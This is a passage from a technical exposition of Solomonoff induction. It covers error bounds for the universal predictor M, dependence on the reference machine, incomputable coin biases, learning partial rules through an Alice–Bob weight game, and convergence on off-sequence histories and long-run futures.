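Random coin flips give 00 with probability 1/4, so as long as the data agree with x, the new machine's M gives the wrong bit a probability of at least 3/4 at each of the N steps. Someone who guesses the more probable bit is wrong every time. The theorem still holds, because the new machine makes the old programs 2N bits longer, which raises the bound. But since N can be arbitrarily large, the theorem guarantees nothing about any fixed finite stretch of data unless we fix the machine independently of the data.

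Hutter accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical translation program. He proposes putting our existing scientific knowledge in front of the data, so that M predicts the continuation of a much longer string. This makes the predictions less sensitive to the choice among reasonable machines. But someone could build the machine above just as easily for the longer string, so the argument still depends heavily on which machines count as "reasonable". One proposal is to accept only machines that have short translation programs to and from some agreed machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* objects that this merely moves the problem to the choice of the agreed machine.

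Even with a fixed machine, keeping the bound proportional to K(μ) depends on using the exact mixture as the predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that predictors can have a total squared error that grows exponentially with K(μ) even when their average divergence from the mixture is arbitrarily small.

### The error still to come

Someone who has already seen some data cares about the errors that remain. If the first l symbols contain most of the information about the source, few errors should follow. Chernov and colleagues made this precise. Let x be the data so far and let K(μ|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces μ when it receives x as input. The expected total error from then on, given x, is at most

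(K(μ|x) + K(l)) · ln 2

plus a constant. This holds for squared differences, Hellinger distances and divergences.

The main example is a source that repeats one image forever, where each image counts as one symbol. An image of 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel can have a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, in which case the original theorem's bound on the total error is more than 4 million. But after the first image, x, a program that receives x as input needs only a few more bits to repeat it, so K(μ|x) is a small constant and so is the bound on the future error. The first prediction can add at most 2 to the total squared error, so the total over the whole sequence is also bounded by a constant. Like every constant in these results, it depends on the reference machine, but it does not depend on the image.

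The proof constructs a semimeasure that agrees with M for the first l symbols and then mixes all the hypotheses again, with new weights 2^(−K(ν|x)) that depend on the data. A program for this semimeasure must specify when the weights change, which takes K(l) bits. M dominates this semimeasure too, and the bound follows.

The K(l) term is necessary. Suppose that the source is a fair coin and the first l tosses have all been 0. M then gives a 1 a probability of roughly 2^(−K(l)), while the true probability is still ½. The divergence at the next step is about ½ · K(l) · ln 2, less a constant. It can be arbitrarily large, even though the fair coin has a very short program. The original bound still holds because l zeros are so improbable that this case hardly affects the average. Chernov and colleagues prove that for every computable source that gives all strings a positive probability, there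 is a computable sequence along which the divergence at every step l is at least K(l)/3, less a constant.

The late switch shows a different problem, which is that K(μ|x) can be small just when M is about to make a nearly total error. Suppose the data so far are exactly m ones and the zeros are about to start. A program can count the data to find m, so K(μ|x) is a small constant. But the count gives the right answer only at that moment. To exclude such programs, Chernov and colleagues define a stricter complexity, K\*(μ|x), which allows only programs that produce μ from x and would still produce μ if more data followed. K\*(μ|x) never rises as data come in.

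They use it to prove a second bound on the future error, (K\*(μ|x) + K(d)) · ln 2 plus a constant. The term d is the randomness deficiency of the data, log₂(M(x)/μ(x)), rounded up to a whole number. The deficiency is large and positive when M assigns the data a much higher probability than μ does, as with the fair coin that lands 0 every time. On a Martin-Löf random sequence, this bound does not grow with the amount of data, whereas K(l) does.

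The improvement can be large. Suppose a source repeats a block of n zeros and a 1 forever, where n is a typical number with 1,000 binary digits. After one block, the bound with K(l) is still about 1,000 · ln 2, because l is as complex as n. In the second bound, K\*(μ|x) is a constant, because a program can read n from the position of the first 1. The deficiency is about −K(n), or roughly −1,000, and describing a number of that size takes at most about 20 bits, apart from the constant.

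The predictor can't use either bound to work out how much error remains, because both depend on the unknown source. A million ones could come from a source that prints ones forever or from one that switches to zeros after 10^100 ones. The second bound is a small constant if the ones continue forever, but if the source will switch, the bound stays at about K(10^100) · ln 2 until it does.

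## Which sources of data does the theorem cover?

Solomonoff's theorem covers any computable source. As Hutter stresses, the bits don't have to be independent, the source may have unlimited memory, and its behaviour may change over time.

Besides deterministic sequences and coins of computable bias, computable sources include Markov chains whose transition probabilities a program can compute. In a Markov chain, the next bit depends only on the last few. For example, rain might follow a rainy day with probability 0.8 and a dry day with probability 0.3. A coin whose bias drifts from 0.9 towards 0.5 on a computable schedule is also a computable source.

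In some computable sources, the probability of the next symbol depends on the whole past. Suppose an urn starts with one ball marked 0 and one marked 1. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, records its mark and returns it with a new ball of the same mark. After n draws with k ones, the next draw is a 1 with probability (k+1)/(n+2). Early draws influence all later ones, and the long-run frequency of ones varies from run to run. A short program can still compute all the probabilities, so Solomonoff's bound holds for the urn as it does for a coin.

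There are only countably many programs, however, and uncountably many probability measures, so most sources in the mathematical sense are not computable.

### Coins with an incomputable bias

If someone picks a coin's bias at random between 0 and 1, it is almost surely a number that no program can compute. Such a coin has no weight in M, so Solomonoff's bound doesn't apply to it. M still predicts it well because M gives a positive weight to the urn, whose probabilities are exactly those of Laplace's rule.

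Let μ be the coin's measure and ρ the urn's. For a string x of n bits, k of which are ones,

μ(x)/ρ(x) = (n+1) · (probability of exactly k ones in n tosses of the coin).

The ratio is therefore at most n+1. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, prove this bound and note that a coin that always lands 1 attains it. For most coins the ratio is much smaller. If the bias is near 0.7, for example, any particular number of ones in a million tosses has a probability of at most about 1/1,150. In general, the largest of these probabilities shrinks like 1/√n, so the ratio grows at most like √n and its logarithm like ½ · ln n. M is at least 2^(−K(ρ)) times ρ, so the expected total divergence between the coin's predictions and M's over n tosses is at most

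½ · ln n + K(ρ) · ln 2

plus a constant that depends on the bias. For a bias near 0.7, the part without K(ρ) comes to about 6.3 after a million tosses and 13.2 after a trillion. Hutter gives a general version for families of sources with d adjustable parameters. Under mild conditions, the growing term is (d/2) · ln n. A Markov chain that remembers one bit has two parameters, so its term is ln n.

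The size of the growing term makes sense because, after n tosses, the data determine the bias to within about 1/√n. That is about ½ · log₂ n binary digits, and each digit adds ln 2 to the divergence. If the bias is computable, a finite program supplies all the digits and the total stops growing.

A slowly growing total doesn't guarantee convergence at every step, so we apply Solomonoff's theorem with the urn as the source. Since Laplace's rule spreads its weight evenly over all biases, running the urn is equivalent to picking a bias at random and tossing that coin forever. By the theorem, when the urn generates the data, M's predictions approach Laplace's (k+1)/(n+2) with probability 1. This probability is an average over the biases, so it must be 1 for almost every bias. Laplace's rule converges to the coin's bias, so for almost every bias, M's predictions converge to the true probabilities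 with probability 1.

For almost every bias θ, however, M's expected total squared error is no longer finite. It grows like θ(1−θ) · ln n, the same rate as the expected total squared error of Laplace's rule, because the expected total squared difference between their predictions is finite. The exceptions include the computable biases, for which Solomonoff's theorem gives a finite total.

This argument works for any computable distribution over biases, so the biases for which M might fail to converge have probability 0 under every such distribution. Ryabko and Hutter conjectured that there are none.

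M contains every coin with a rational bias, which may make their conjecture look easy to prove. Hutter studied mixtures that contain only coins and found that convergence depends on whether the biases are dense, meaning that every interval contains at least one. His theorem concerns coins in the mixture, but the argument also works for a coin outside it. If the biases are dense, the mixture contains coins very close to the true bias θ, and coins further away lose their share of the weight as the data come in. The mixture's predictions then approach θ. If the biases have a gap, the predictions may not converge. Suppose the mixture contains only the biases ¼ and ¾ and the true coin is fair. The ratio of the two weights depends on the number of ones minus the number of zeros, which wanders arbitrarily far in both directions, so the mixture's prediction keeps swinging between values near ¼ and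 values near ¾.

M contains many hypotheses besides coins, and Ryabko and Hutter show that adding a hypothesis can stop a good predictor from converging. In their example, the source prints only ones. One predictor gives the n-th bit a probability of n/(n+1) of being a 1, so it converges. Another gives a 1 probability 1 except at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where each number is the square of the one before. At step 65,536 it gives a 1 a probability of only 256/65,536, and it makes similar errors at the other special steps. By then it has predicted so much better than the first that it holds over 99% of the weight in a mixture that started with equal weights. The mixture therefore gives the 1 a probability of about 0.006, and such failures recur forever. M can't fail like this on a sequence of ones, because that sequence has its own positive weight in M. A coin with an incomputable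 bias has no such weight, so dominance doesn't rule out the same kind of failure.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes several grades of convergence. A predictor merges strongly with a source if the predictor's probabilities for all events converge to the true ones, including events about the whole infinite future, such as "the long-run frequency of ones is 0.7". M merges strongly with every computable source. Weak merging requires this convergence only for the next few bits, and almost weak merging requires only that the average error on the next few bits goes to 0 over time. The thesis argues that M merges almost weakly, but not strongly, with a coin of incomputable bias. By the urn argument, M merges weakly with the coin for almost every bias, because M merges strongly with the urn, and the urn's probabilities for the next few bits approach the coin's.

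The thesis's argument against strong merging wrongly assumes that if θ is incomputable, M gives probability 0 to the event that the frequency of ones tends to θ. For a counterexample, let θ be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n for which the n-th program halts. This θ is incomputable, but a computable source can toss, at step t, a coin whose probability of giving a one is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n ≤ t for which the n-th program halts within t steps. The frequency of ones then almost surely tends to θ, so M gives this event a positive probability.

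The conclusion is still correct. If M merged strongly with the coin, then after some finite history it would give most of its probability to long continuations in which the frequency of ones is close to θ. A program that contained this history could approximate M from below until it found where most of the probability lay. It could then compute θ, but θ is uncomputable. No predictor merges strongly with every coin, so this weakness isn't specific to M.

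### Convergence on average

Ryabko and Hutter generalise dominance by letting the constant shrink as strings get longer. A predictor ρ dominates a source μ with coefficients cₙ if ρ(x) ≥ cₙ · μ(x) for every string x of length n. Solomonoff's theorem covers the case where cₙ stays above a fixed positive number. When M predicts a coin with an incomputable bias, cₙ is a constant divided by n+1.

The expected total divergence over n steps is at most ln(1/cₙ), by the same proof as before, so the expected average per step is at most ln(1/cₙ)/n. This goes to 0 whenever cₙ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For the average error itself to go to 0 almost surely, Ryabko and Hutter require that the terms (ln(1/cₙ))²/n² have a finite sum, which holds if cₙ shrinks like a power of 1/n. If cₙ shrinks like 2⁻ⁿ, dominance at that rate doesn't guarantee convergence, because M contains the fair coin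 and so dominates every source at that rate.

If the coefficients cₙ shrink toward zero, convergence at every step is not guaranteed, however slowly they shrink. Suppose a source prints only ones, and a predictor is certain of a 1 except at rare steps, where it gives each bit a probability of ½. The coefficient halves at each of these steps. Making the steps rarer makes cₙ shrink as slowly as we like, but an error of ½ still recurs forever. Similarly, a predictor can converge on average for all stationary sources, but no predictor converges at every step for all of them.

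Some sequences that no program can print have slowly shrinking coefficients. One example is the sequence whose n-th bit is 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it does not. A program that contains the number of halting programs among the first n can run all n of them until that many have halted. The others never will, so it can then print the first n bits. The number takes only about log₂ n bits to write down, so M gives the first n bits of the sequence a probability of roughly 1/n, apart from a constant and a slowly varying factor. By the halving argument used earlier for computable sequences, someone who always guesses the bit to which M gives the higher probability is wrong at most about 20 times in the first million bits, plus a constant that depends on the reference machine and a smaller term for describing the length.

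### Sources that may stop

M is a mixture of semimeasures, but the theorem requires the source to be a proper measure. If the source is only a semimeasure, it is unclear what convergence should mean. The program described earlier simulates the 0.7 coin but has a 0.1 chance of stopping before each toss. It almost surely prints only finitely many bits, so there is no infinite sequence along which M's predictions could converge.

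The proof also fails, because it requires the divergence at each step to be nonnegative. If the source assigns 0.63 and 0.27 to the two possible next bits and the predictor assigns 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is about −0.095. Negative terms like this could cancel large positive ones, so a finite total would no longer limit the errors.

If the program has a positive probability c of printing forever, we can restrict attention to the runs that never stop. Let P(x) be the probability that such a run begins with x, and let ν be the program's semimeasure. Then ν(x) ≥ c · P(x), and so

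M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · c · P(x).

This is dominance with a fixed constant, so Solomonoff's proof works for P. The bound on the expected total squared error increases by ½ · ln(1/c).

The theorem covers every computable P, but it also covers some that are not computable. The program in an earlier example prints n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ and then prints ones forever if the n-th program halts. Among its runs that never stop, n zeros followed by a 1 have a positive probability only if the n-th program halts, so computing P would solve the halting problem. M's predictions still converge to P's, with a finite expected total squared error.

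### A guarantee for every sequence

One result about M needs no assumption about the source. It measures a predictor by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. A probability of ½ costs one bit, and a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits. The losses along a string x add up to −log₂ of the predictor's probability for x. For every computable predictor ρ and every string x, dominance gives

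−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ρ(x) + K(ρ).

M's cumulative log loss therefore never exceeds that of a computable predictor by more than the length of the predictor's program. For example, the 0.7 coin has a log loss of about 881,291 bits on any string of a million bits with exactly 700,000 ones. M's loss is higher by at most the length of the coin's program, even if an adversary chose the order of the bits. If the order has a pattern that another program can use, M's loss is also at most that program's loss plus the program's length.

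Sterkenburg proves the corresponding bound for mixtures in general and compares this kind of optimality to an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach accepted that nobody could prove that induction will succeed, but argued that it would succeed if any method could. The log-loss bound supports a similar claim, that M will succeed if any computable predictor does, although M itself is not computable.

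The bound doesn't guarantee that M's predictions converge to those of ρ, because a gain at one step can offset a loss at another. In an example from Hutter, a mixture gives equal weights to two coins with biases ¼ and ¾, and the data are 010101… forever. The mixture's probability for a 1 alternates between ½ and ⅜. Compared with the ¼ coin, the mixture loses 0.585 bits more on every 0 and 0.585 bits less on every 1. Its cumulative loss is never more than 0.585 bits above the coin's, but its probability for a 1 always differs from ¼ by at least ⅛.

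Solomonoff's theorem assumes that the data come from the same source we compare M with. The expected difference in log loss at each step is then a divergence, which is never negative, so the expected differences can't cancel across steps. On an arbitrary sequence, we don't average over the source's possible outcomes, so the differences can be negative at some steps and cancel positive ones at others.

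Sterkenburg also considers the stronger requirement that a mixture converge on every sequence on which one of its members does, where convergence means that the probability of the bit that actually comes next goes to 1. He rejects this as too demanding, and for small mixtures he is right, as Ryabko and Hutter's example with the sequence of ones shows. But M meets the requirement for computable predictors. If a computable predictor converges on a sequence, then from some point on it gives every correct bit a probability above 0.9. A program that contains the earlier bits can use the predictor to print the rest, so the sequence is computable and M converges on it.

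The log-loss guarantee is also only relative. If every computable predictor does badly on a sequence, M can do badly too. On some sequences, M never gives the next bit a probability above ½. Every computable predictor ρ has a log loss of at least n − K(ρ) on the first n bits of such a sequence.

### Is computability a weak assumption?

Rathmanner and Hutter consider it a weak assumption that the source is computable. Hutter argues elsewhere that we can safely ignore incomputable sources. He calls the class of computable distributions large for practical purposes and says that finding an incomputable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis. But the original thesis concerns what people can calculate by following rules. Hutter's argument depends on a physical version, according to which nature is computable.

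Sterkenburg finds that claim hard to evaluate. He follows the philosopher Colin Howson in treating computability as an inductive assumption, which may be very general but still excludes some possibilities. He also quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who quipped that nature, as far as he knew, is not subject to statisticians' computational limits.

If coins' biases vary continuously, the computability assumption is false for almost every coin. But the consequences are mild, because M's predictions still converge for almost every bias and the expected total divergence grows only logarithmically. Whether the theorem applies also depends on what we call the source. Suppose a mint makes coins with biases drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and we toss one of them forever. The whole process, including the choice of the coin, is a computable source with the same probabilities as the urn. M's expected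 total squared error is finite if we compare its predictions with the probabilities for the whole process, which are those of Laplace's rule, but for almost every coin it is infinite if we compare them with the coin's own bias.

This defence of M depends on Laplace's rule being computable and predicting every coin well. More generally, Hutter states that M predicts a source well on average if the expected total divergence of some computable predictor grows more slowly than n. Some sources don't meet this condition, such as a fixed infinite record of fair coin tosses treated as a deterministic source. Each bit in the record then has a true probability of 1, but M's probability for the next bit almost surely approaches ½, and no computable predictor does much better.

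Ryabko and Hutter point out that every predictor errs at every step on some source, so any guarantee has to assume something about the source. Sterkenburg is therefore right that computability is a substantive assumption, even though M still predicts well on many sources that violate it. Hutter's advice to ignore incomputable sources is reasonable when some computable predictor does well on them, but the theorem can't establish whether one does, because that is a fact about the world.

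## What happens when only part of the data follows a computable rule?

In a sequence such as 00 11 00 00 11 00 …, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Anyone who notices the rule can predict the even-numbered bits perfectly. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter remarked that every child would soon do so, and asked whether Solomonoff's predictor does too.

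If the odd bits come from a computable source, so does the whole sequence, and Solomonoff's theorem applies. If they are arbitrary, the whole sequence may have no computable source. The log-loss guarantee still holds, but it doesn't show that M learns to predict the even bits. M contains a source that tosses a fair coin for each odd bit and copies the result to the next even bit. That source has a log loss of one bit per pair, so M's log loss over n pairs is at most n bits plus a constant. But M could stay within this bound while predicting the even bits badly, if it did better than a fair coin on the odd bits.

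The same problem arises in online classification, where a predictor sees an input, predicts its label and then learns the correct label. Writing the inputs and labels one after another turns the task into sequence prediction. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. A short program can do this from the video files, but any realistic distribution over films would be very complex, and they doubt that it is clear what "realistic" means here. Solomonoff's bound depends on the complexity of the whole source, including the part that produces the films, although the task is only to predict the labels.

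### The normalised predictor learns the rule

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) gave the first answer in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. In their theorem, a rule is a program that reads the bits so far and either predicts the next one or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and is never wrong, then the normalised predictor's probability for the bit the rule predicts goes to 1, whatever the other bits are.

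The proof limits the probability of the wrong bit. Take all strings that follow the rule until their last bit and break it there. None of them is the beginning of another, so by the argument used earlier for single errors on a computable sequence, M's value for such a string y is at most a constant times 2^(−K(y)), where K(y) is the length of the shortest program that prints y and then halts. Let x be the data up to and including a bit that the rule predicted. Changing the last bit of x changes its complexity by at most a constant, so the normalised predictor's error at that step is at most a constant times

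r(x) = 2^(−K(x)) / M(x).

The remaining step is to show that r(x) goes to 0 along every infinite sequence. This is not obvious, because r stays above a fixed constant on the strings made of n zeros followed by a 1, though no two of these strings begin the same sequence. Lattimore and colleagues cite an unpublished 2010 note by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky for this step. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, but their own work gives a proof, explained below.

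The rule must normally return an answer for every string. Lattimore and colleagues also allow rules that run forever on some strings, as long as they either predict or abstain at every step of the actual sequence. They suspect that the theorem fails without this condition. One rule that violates it predicts the sequence that records which programs halt, by running the n-th program and predicting a 1 once it halts. This rule is never wrong, but if the program never halts, the rule runs forever without predicting or abstaining.

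### Where the lost probability goes

Lattimore and colleagues also construct a sequence of repeated bits on which M, without normalisation, gives the even bits a probability that does not converge to 1. The missing probability goes to programs that stop after printing the data so far, while the wrong bit's share becomes negligible compared with the right bit's. If M gives the right bit 0.6 and the wrong bit 0.001, for example, the normalised predictor gives the right bit about 0.998.

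The construction of the sequence starts with a number n and an empty string z, and approximates M from below. Whenever the estimate for z0 or z1 rises above 2⁻ⁿ, it extends z by the other bit. Each extension abandons a branch with probability above 2⁻ⁿ, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ extensions. At the end, M gives z0 and z1 at most 2⁻ⁿ each, but M(z) is much larger. A program that contains n can carry out this procedure and print z as it grows, so M(z) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), which shrinks no faster than 1/n². For n = 100, the two continuations together have a probability of at most 2⁻⁹⁹, whereas z has at least about 1/10,000, apart from the constant. Nearly all the probability at z therefore comes from programs that print nothing after z. Joining such strings and doubling every bit gives a sequence on which the leak exceeds a fixed level at infinitely many even positions.

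*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) points out that the construction uses M's own predictions to choose the odd bits. A computable source produces such a sequence with probability 0, because the expected total of the missing probability is finite under that source.

The failure matters little for guessing the next bit. The probability M gives to the correct even bit stays above a positive constant and eventually always exceeds the probability it gives to the wrong one. Rescaling does not make the next-bit predictions harder to approximate, as Lattimore and colleagues note, because estimates of M's own predictions may already rise and fall. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the failure occurs for some universal semimeasures and not others, which is plausible because the proof relies on programs that stop.

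### The total error can be infinite

Lattimore and colleagues suggested that the normalised predictor's total error on the bits a rule predicts might be at most a constant times the rule's complexity. This limit would have been close to the bound of k · ln 2 that holds for a wholly computable sequence with a k-bit program. The suggested limit is false, even for repeated bits.

For this rule, the error at an even position equals r(x) up to constant factors, where x is now the string of odd bits so far. The argument above gives the upper bound. The lower bound holds because a program that prints x needs only a fixed number of extra bits to double every bit and get the last copy wrong, while M assigns the doubled string at most a constant times M(x), since a program can delete the copies from any output. The total error on the even bits is therefore finite exactly when the values of r along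 the odd bits have a finite sum.

Andreev and Kumok (2014) had already proved that this sum can be infinite, in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*, answering a question from Joseph Miller. It can be infinite even when the n-th odd bit just records whether a certain program, which lists numbers forever, ever lists n.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov found out how fast the total can grow. For infinitely many lengths N, some string of N bits that follows the rule has a total error of at least a constant times

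log N / (log log N)².

The proof is for the rule that every even bit is 0, and it also works for repeated bits. In classification, the bound applies even to a classifier that labels every input 0. The growth is extremely slow. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant, the formula gives about 1.2 for a billion bits and about 10 for 2^1024 bits. For any rule with a k-bit program, the total error over N bits is at most a constant times k² · 2ᵏ · (log N)² · (log log N)².

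The total error on the even bits can also be infinite only if the odd bits are very unusual. Suppose the odd bits come from a computable source, and let μ be the source of the whole sequence. The true probability of each even bit is 1, so the error on that bit is at most the divergence, as on a computable sequence. The expected total error on the even bits is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2, so the total is infinite with probability 0.

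### A game of weights and flow

The proofs of the lower and upper bounds both use a game between Alice and Bob. Alice puts weights on strings, and her weights may sum to at most 1. Bob builds a semimeasure, which we can picture as one unit of water that enters at the empty string and divides at each branch. They take turns, and neither may lower a value already set. Alice tries to make the sum of the ratios of her weight to Bob's flow large along some infinite sequence, while Bob tries to keep it small along every sequence.

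The game is relevant because, up to constant factors, 2^(−K(x)) is the largest weight that a program can approximate from below, and M is the largest such flow. If Alice has a computable winning strategy, she can play it against M. Her weights are then at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)), so r has a large sum somewhere. If Bob has a computable winning strategy, he can play it against the weights 2^(−K(x)). M then dominates his flow, so r has a small sum everywhere.

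Alice has an advantage because she doesn't have to place all her weights at once. If she did, Bob could keep every sum to at most 1 by dividing the flow in proportion to the weights beyond each branch. In an example from Andreev and Kumok, she puts ¼ on the string 0 and ¼ on 00, and keeps ½ in reserve.

- If Bob sends less than ½ to 0, both ratios are above ½ and their sum is above 1.
- If he sends more than ½ to 0, he has less than ½ left for the string 1. Alice puts her reserve there and gets a ratio above 1.
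- If he sends exactly ½ to 0, he has to pass all of it on to 00 to keep the sum at 1. Alice then puts her reserve on 01, which can receive at most ½, and the sum is at least ¼ + 1.

Alice can exceed any limit by nesting such strategies. In Bauwens and Kuznetsov's version, raising the sum by 1 multiplies the length of the strings by at most a constant factor, so the sum grows like log N. Her strategy depends on N, and the division by (log log N)² comes from having to describe N.

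Bob can limit the number of large ratios, even though he can't keep the plain sum bounded. For each i, whenever i(i+1)·2ⁱ strings along one path all have ratios above 2⁻ⁱ, he sends just enough flow down that path to lower one of the ratios to 2⁻ⁱ. Sending an amount δ uses up δ/2ⁱ of Alice's excess weight at each of the strings, or i(i+1)·δ altogether. Alice's total weight is at most 1, so Bob sends at most 1/(i(i+1)) for this value of i. These limits sum to 1 over all i, so he never runs out of flow.

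It follows that fewer than i(i+1)·2ⁱ ratios along any sequence exceed 2⁻ⁱ. The ratios between 2⁻ⁱ and twice that number contribute at most 4i(i+1)/2ⁱ to the sum of squares, and these contributions have a finite total over all i. The same argument shows that the sum is finite for any power above 1. It gives no finite bound for the plain sum, because the limit for each range is then 2i(i+1), which grows with i.

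Bob's strategy also gives the result that the 2011 proof took from the unpublished note. If he plays against the weights 2^(−K(x)), only finitely many values of r along any sequence can exceed a given positive level, so r goes to 0. The convergence theorem of Lattimore and colleagues therefore no longer depends on an unpublished proof.

### How the bounds depend on the length of the rule

The sums of higher powers are finite, but the bounds on them can be enormous. The table shows how these bounds depend on the program length k, leaving out constants. The last column uses base-2 logarithms.

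| What has a k-bit program | What the bound limits | Bound | For k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence | Sum of errors | k · ln 2 | 69 |
| A rule for some of the bits | Sum of squared errors | k⁴ · 4ᵏ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁸ |
| A classifier with a time limit | Sum of squared errors | k³ · (log k)⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁹ |

For a computable sequence, the bound depends on the dominance constant 2⁻ᵏ only through its logarithm, because the proof uses the product of M's predictions. For a partial rule, that product also includes M's predictions for the bits that the rule leaves open, so the argument fails. The proof instead compares M with Bob's flow, which M dominates with a constant of roughly 2⁻ᵏ. Each error can therefore be 2ᵏ times as large as the ratio in the game, and the squared error 4ᵏ times as large as the squared ratio. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether this exponential growth in k is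 necessary.

The factor of 2ᵏ disappears for classifiers that answer within a fixed computable time limit. The labels come at the same positions whichever classifier is correct, so Bob can play against all the classifiers of up to k bits at once. At each label, he follows the majority of the classifiers that agree with the data so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of them drop out, which can happen only about k times. The program for Bob's flow therefore needs to contain k but not the classifier itself, which removes the factor of 2ᵏ. The time limit lets this program list the classifiers without waiting for ones that never answer. A different limit changes the constant in the bound.

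### Predictors that leave the inputs open

The bound of k · ln 2 returns if the predictor doesn't have to predict the inputs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show this for a universal online semimeasure, which takes each input as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. The product of its predictions then includes only the probabilities of labels, so the short proof for computable sequences works again. For a classifier with a k-bit program, the total error is at most k · ln 2 plus a constant, whatever the inputs are and even without normalisation. But this predictor needs the label positions specified in advance, whereas normalised M can learn a rule at any positions.

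All these theorems concern rules that fix a bit with certainty. Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens if a rule fixes only a probability, such as a label that is 1 in 90% of cases. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* describes such partial knowledge by a lower and an upper limit on the probability of the next bit. When a rule makes no prediction, the limits are 0 and 1. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) constructs a different predictor for a countable list of these partial descriptions. The construction assigns each description a set of imaginary gamblers whose bets are sure to profit if the description is true. Under some technical conditions, the forecasts almost surely converge to every description on the list that is true of the source, even if an adversary who sees the forecasts chooses everything the description leaves open.

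## What does the theorem say about outcomes and histories that did not occur?

All the results so far compare M's predictions with the true ones after the bits that actually occurred. But M assigns a probability to every finite string, including strings that never occur. "Off-sequence" can mean a next bit that could have occurred but did not, a long continuation of the actual history, or a history that differs from the actual one at some earlier step. M's probabilities converge to the true ones for next bits and long continuations, but there is no guarantee that they do for histories that differ from the actual one.

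### The bit that did not come

Hutter and Muchnik call the bit that occurs at a step on-sequence and the other bit off-sequence. The difference between M's probability and the true one goes to 0 almost surely for both bits. The ratio of M's probability to the true one goes to 1 for the on-sequence bit but can grow without limit for the off-sequence bit.

In their example, the source prints a 1 at step n with probability ½·n⁻³, whatever came before. The probability that it never prints a 1 is the product of all the factors 1 − ½·n⁻³, which is about 0.45. Endless zeros are therefore no rare exception, since this source produces them almost half the time. After the zeros that come before step n, M's probability of a 1 is again roughly 2^(−K(n)). Since K(n) is at most 2·log₂ n plus a constant, this is at least a constant times 1/n², and so

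M(1|past) / μ(1|past) ≥ constant · 2n.

At step 1,000, the true probability of a 1 is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ignoring the constant, M's probability is at least 10⁻⁶, which is 2,000 times as high. Both probabilities go to 0, so their difference does too.

The bound on the total divergence allows this because overestimating the probability of a rare bit adds little to it. If the true probability of a 1 is nearly 0 and M's is a small number q, the divergence at that step is at most about q, however large the ratio. The values 2^(−K(n)) have a finite sum, so the total stays finite. The earlier source that prints a 1 at step t with probability 1/t is different, because it keeps printing 1s forever and the ratio of M's probability to the true one has to approach 1 at those steps. In the present example, the expected number of 1s is only about 0.6, and the source almost surely stops printing them.

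M can't underestimate the other bit so badly. For a history x,

M(1|x) / μ(1|x) = (M(x1)/μ(x1)) · (μ(x)/M(x)).

Dominance keeps the first factor above w. The second factor almost surely stays above some positive number, because the probability that M(x)/μ(x) ever exceeds a number C is at most 1/C. (None of the strings at which the ratio first exceeds C is a prefix of another, so M's values for them sum to at most 1 and μ's values sum to at most 1/C.) M therefore gives the other bit at least a fixed fraction of its true probability along almost every history. In the all-zeros case, that fraction is at least 0.45·w.

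Convergence of the differences is enough to value bets accurately only when the payoffs are bounded; otherwise the ratio matters too. If a bet pays 1 when the next bit is a 1, M's estimate of its worth converges to the true worth. Suppose instead that the bet pays n³ at step n, and that the true probability of a 1 is 1/(2n³). The bet's true worth is always ½, but if every bit is a 0, M's estimate grows at least in proportion to n.

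### Futures that continue the history

Predictions of the next bit can converge while predictions about the long run stay wrong. Suppose each bit records whether a raven is black, and all of the first million ravens are. Laplace's rule then gives the next raven a probability of 1,000,001/1,000,002 of being black. It gives the next k ravens a probability of 1,000,001/(1,000,001 + k) of all being black, which goes to 0 as k grows. Laplace's rule therefore gives "all ravens are black" probability 0, no matter how many black ravens have appeared.

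M does better because its value for a string of n ones approaches a positive limit, L. The value cannot rise as n grows, and dominance keeps it above a positive constant. After n black ravens, M's probability that all the others are black is L divided by its value for n ones, and this ratio goes to 1 as n grows. In the earlier mixture of a fair coin and "always 1", the corresponding probability is the current weight of "always 1", which was 0.914 after five 1s.

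*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses Rathmanner and Hutter's ravens to illustrate a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. The theorem is about events, which are sets of infinite sequences. As Hutter explains, the probabilities of finite strings determine the probability of every event, so we can compare a predictor and a source on all events. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For events that depend only on the next k bits, this distance is half the sum, over all k-bit strings, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities of each string. It never decreases as k grows.

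Blackwell and Dubins assume that every event with positive probability under the source also has positive probability under the predictor. They conclude that the total variation distance between the two distributions over the whole future, given the history so far, almost surely goes to 0 as the history grows. This is strong merging, and M achieves it for every computable source because it gives every event at least w times its true probability. Their assumption is weaker than dominance because it allows a predictor to underestimate the probability of longer runs of ones by an ever larger factor, as long as an endless run of ones has probability 0 under the source.

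For M, merging also follows from the bound on the total divergence. Let D be the expected divergence still to come, given the history so far. D equals the divergence between the true and predicted distributions over the whole future, by the same splitting of logarithms as in Solomonoff's proof. Suppose an event has true probability y and predicted probability z. Grouping futures by whether they fall in the event cannot increase the divergence, so the inequality from Solomonoff's proof gives D ≥ 2(y−z)². This holds for every event, so the total variation distance is at most √(D/2).

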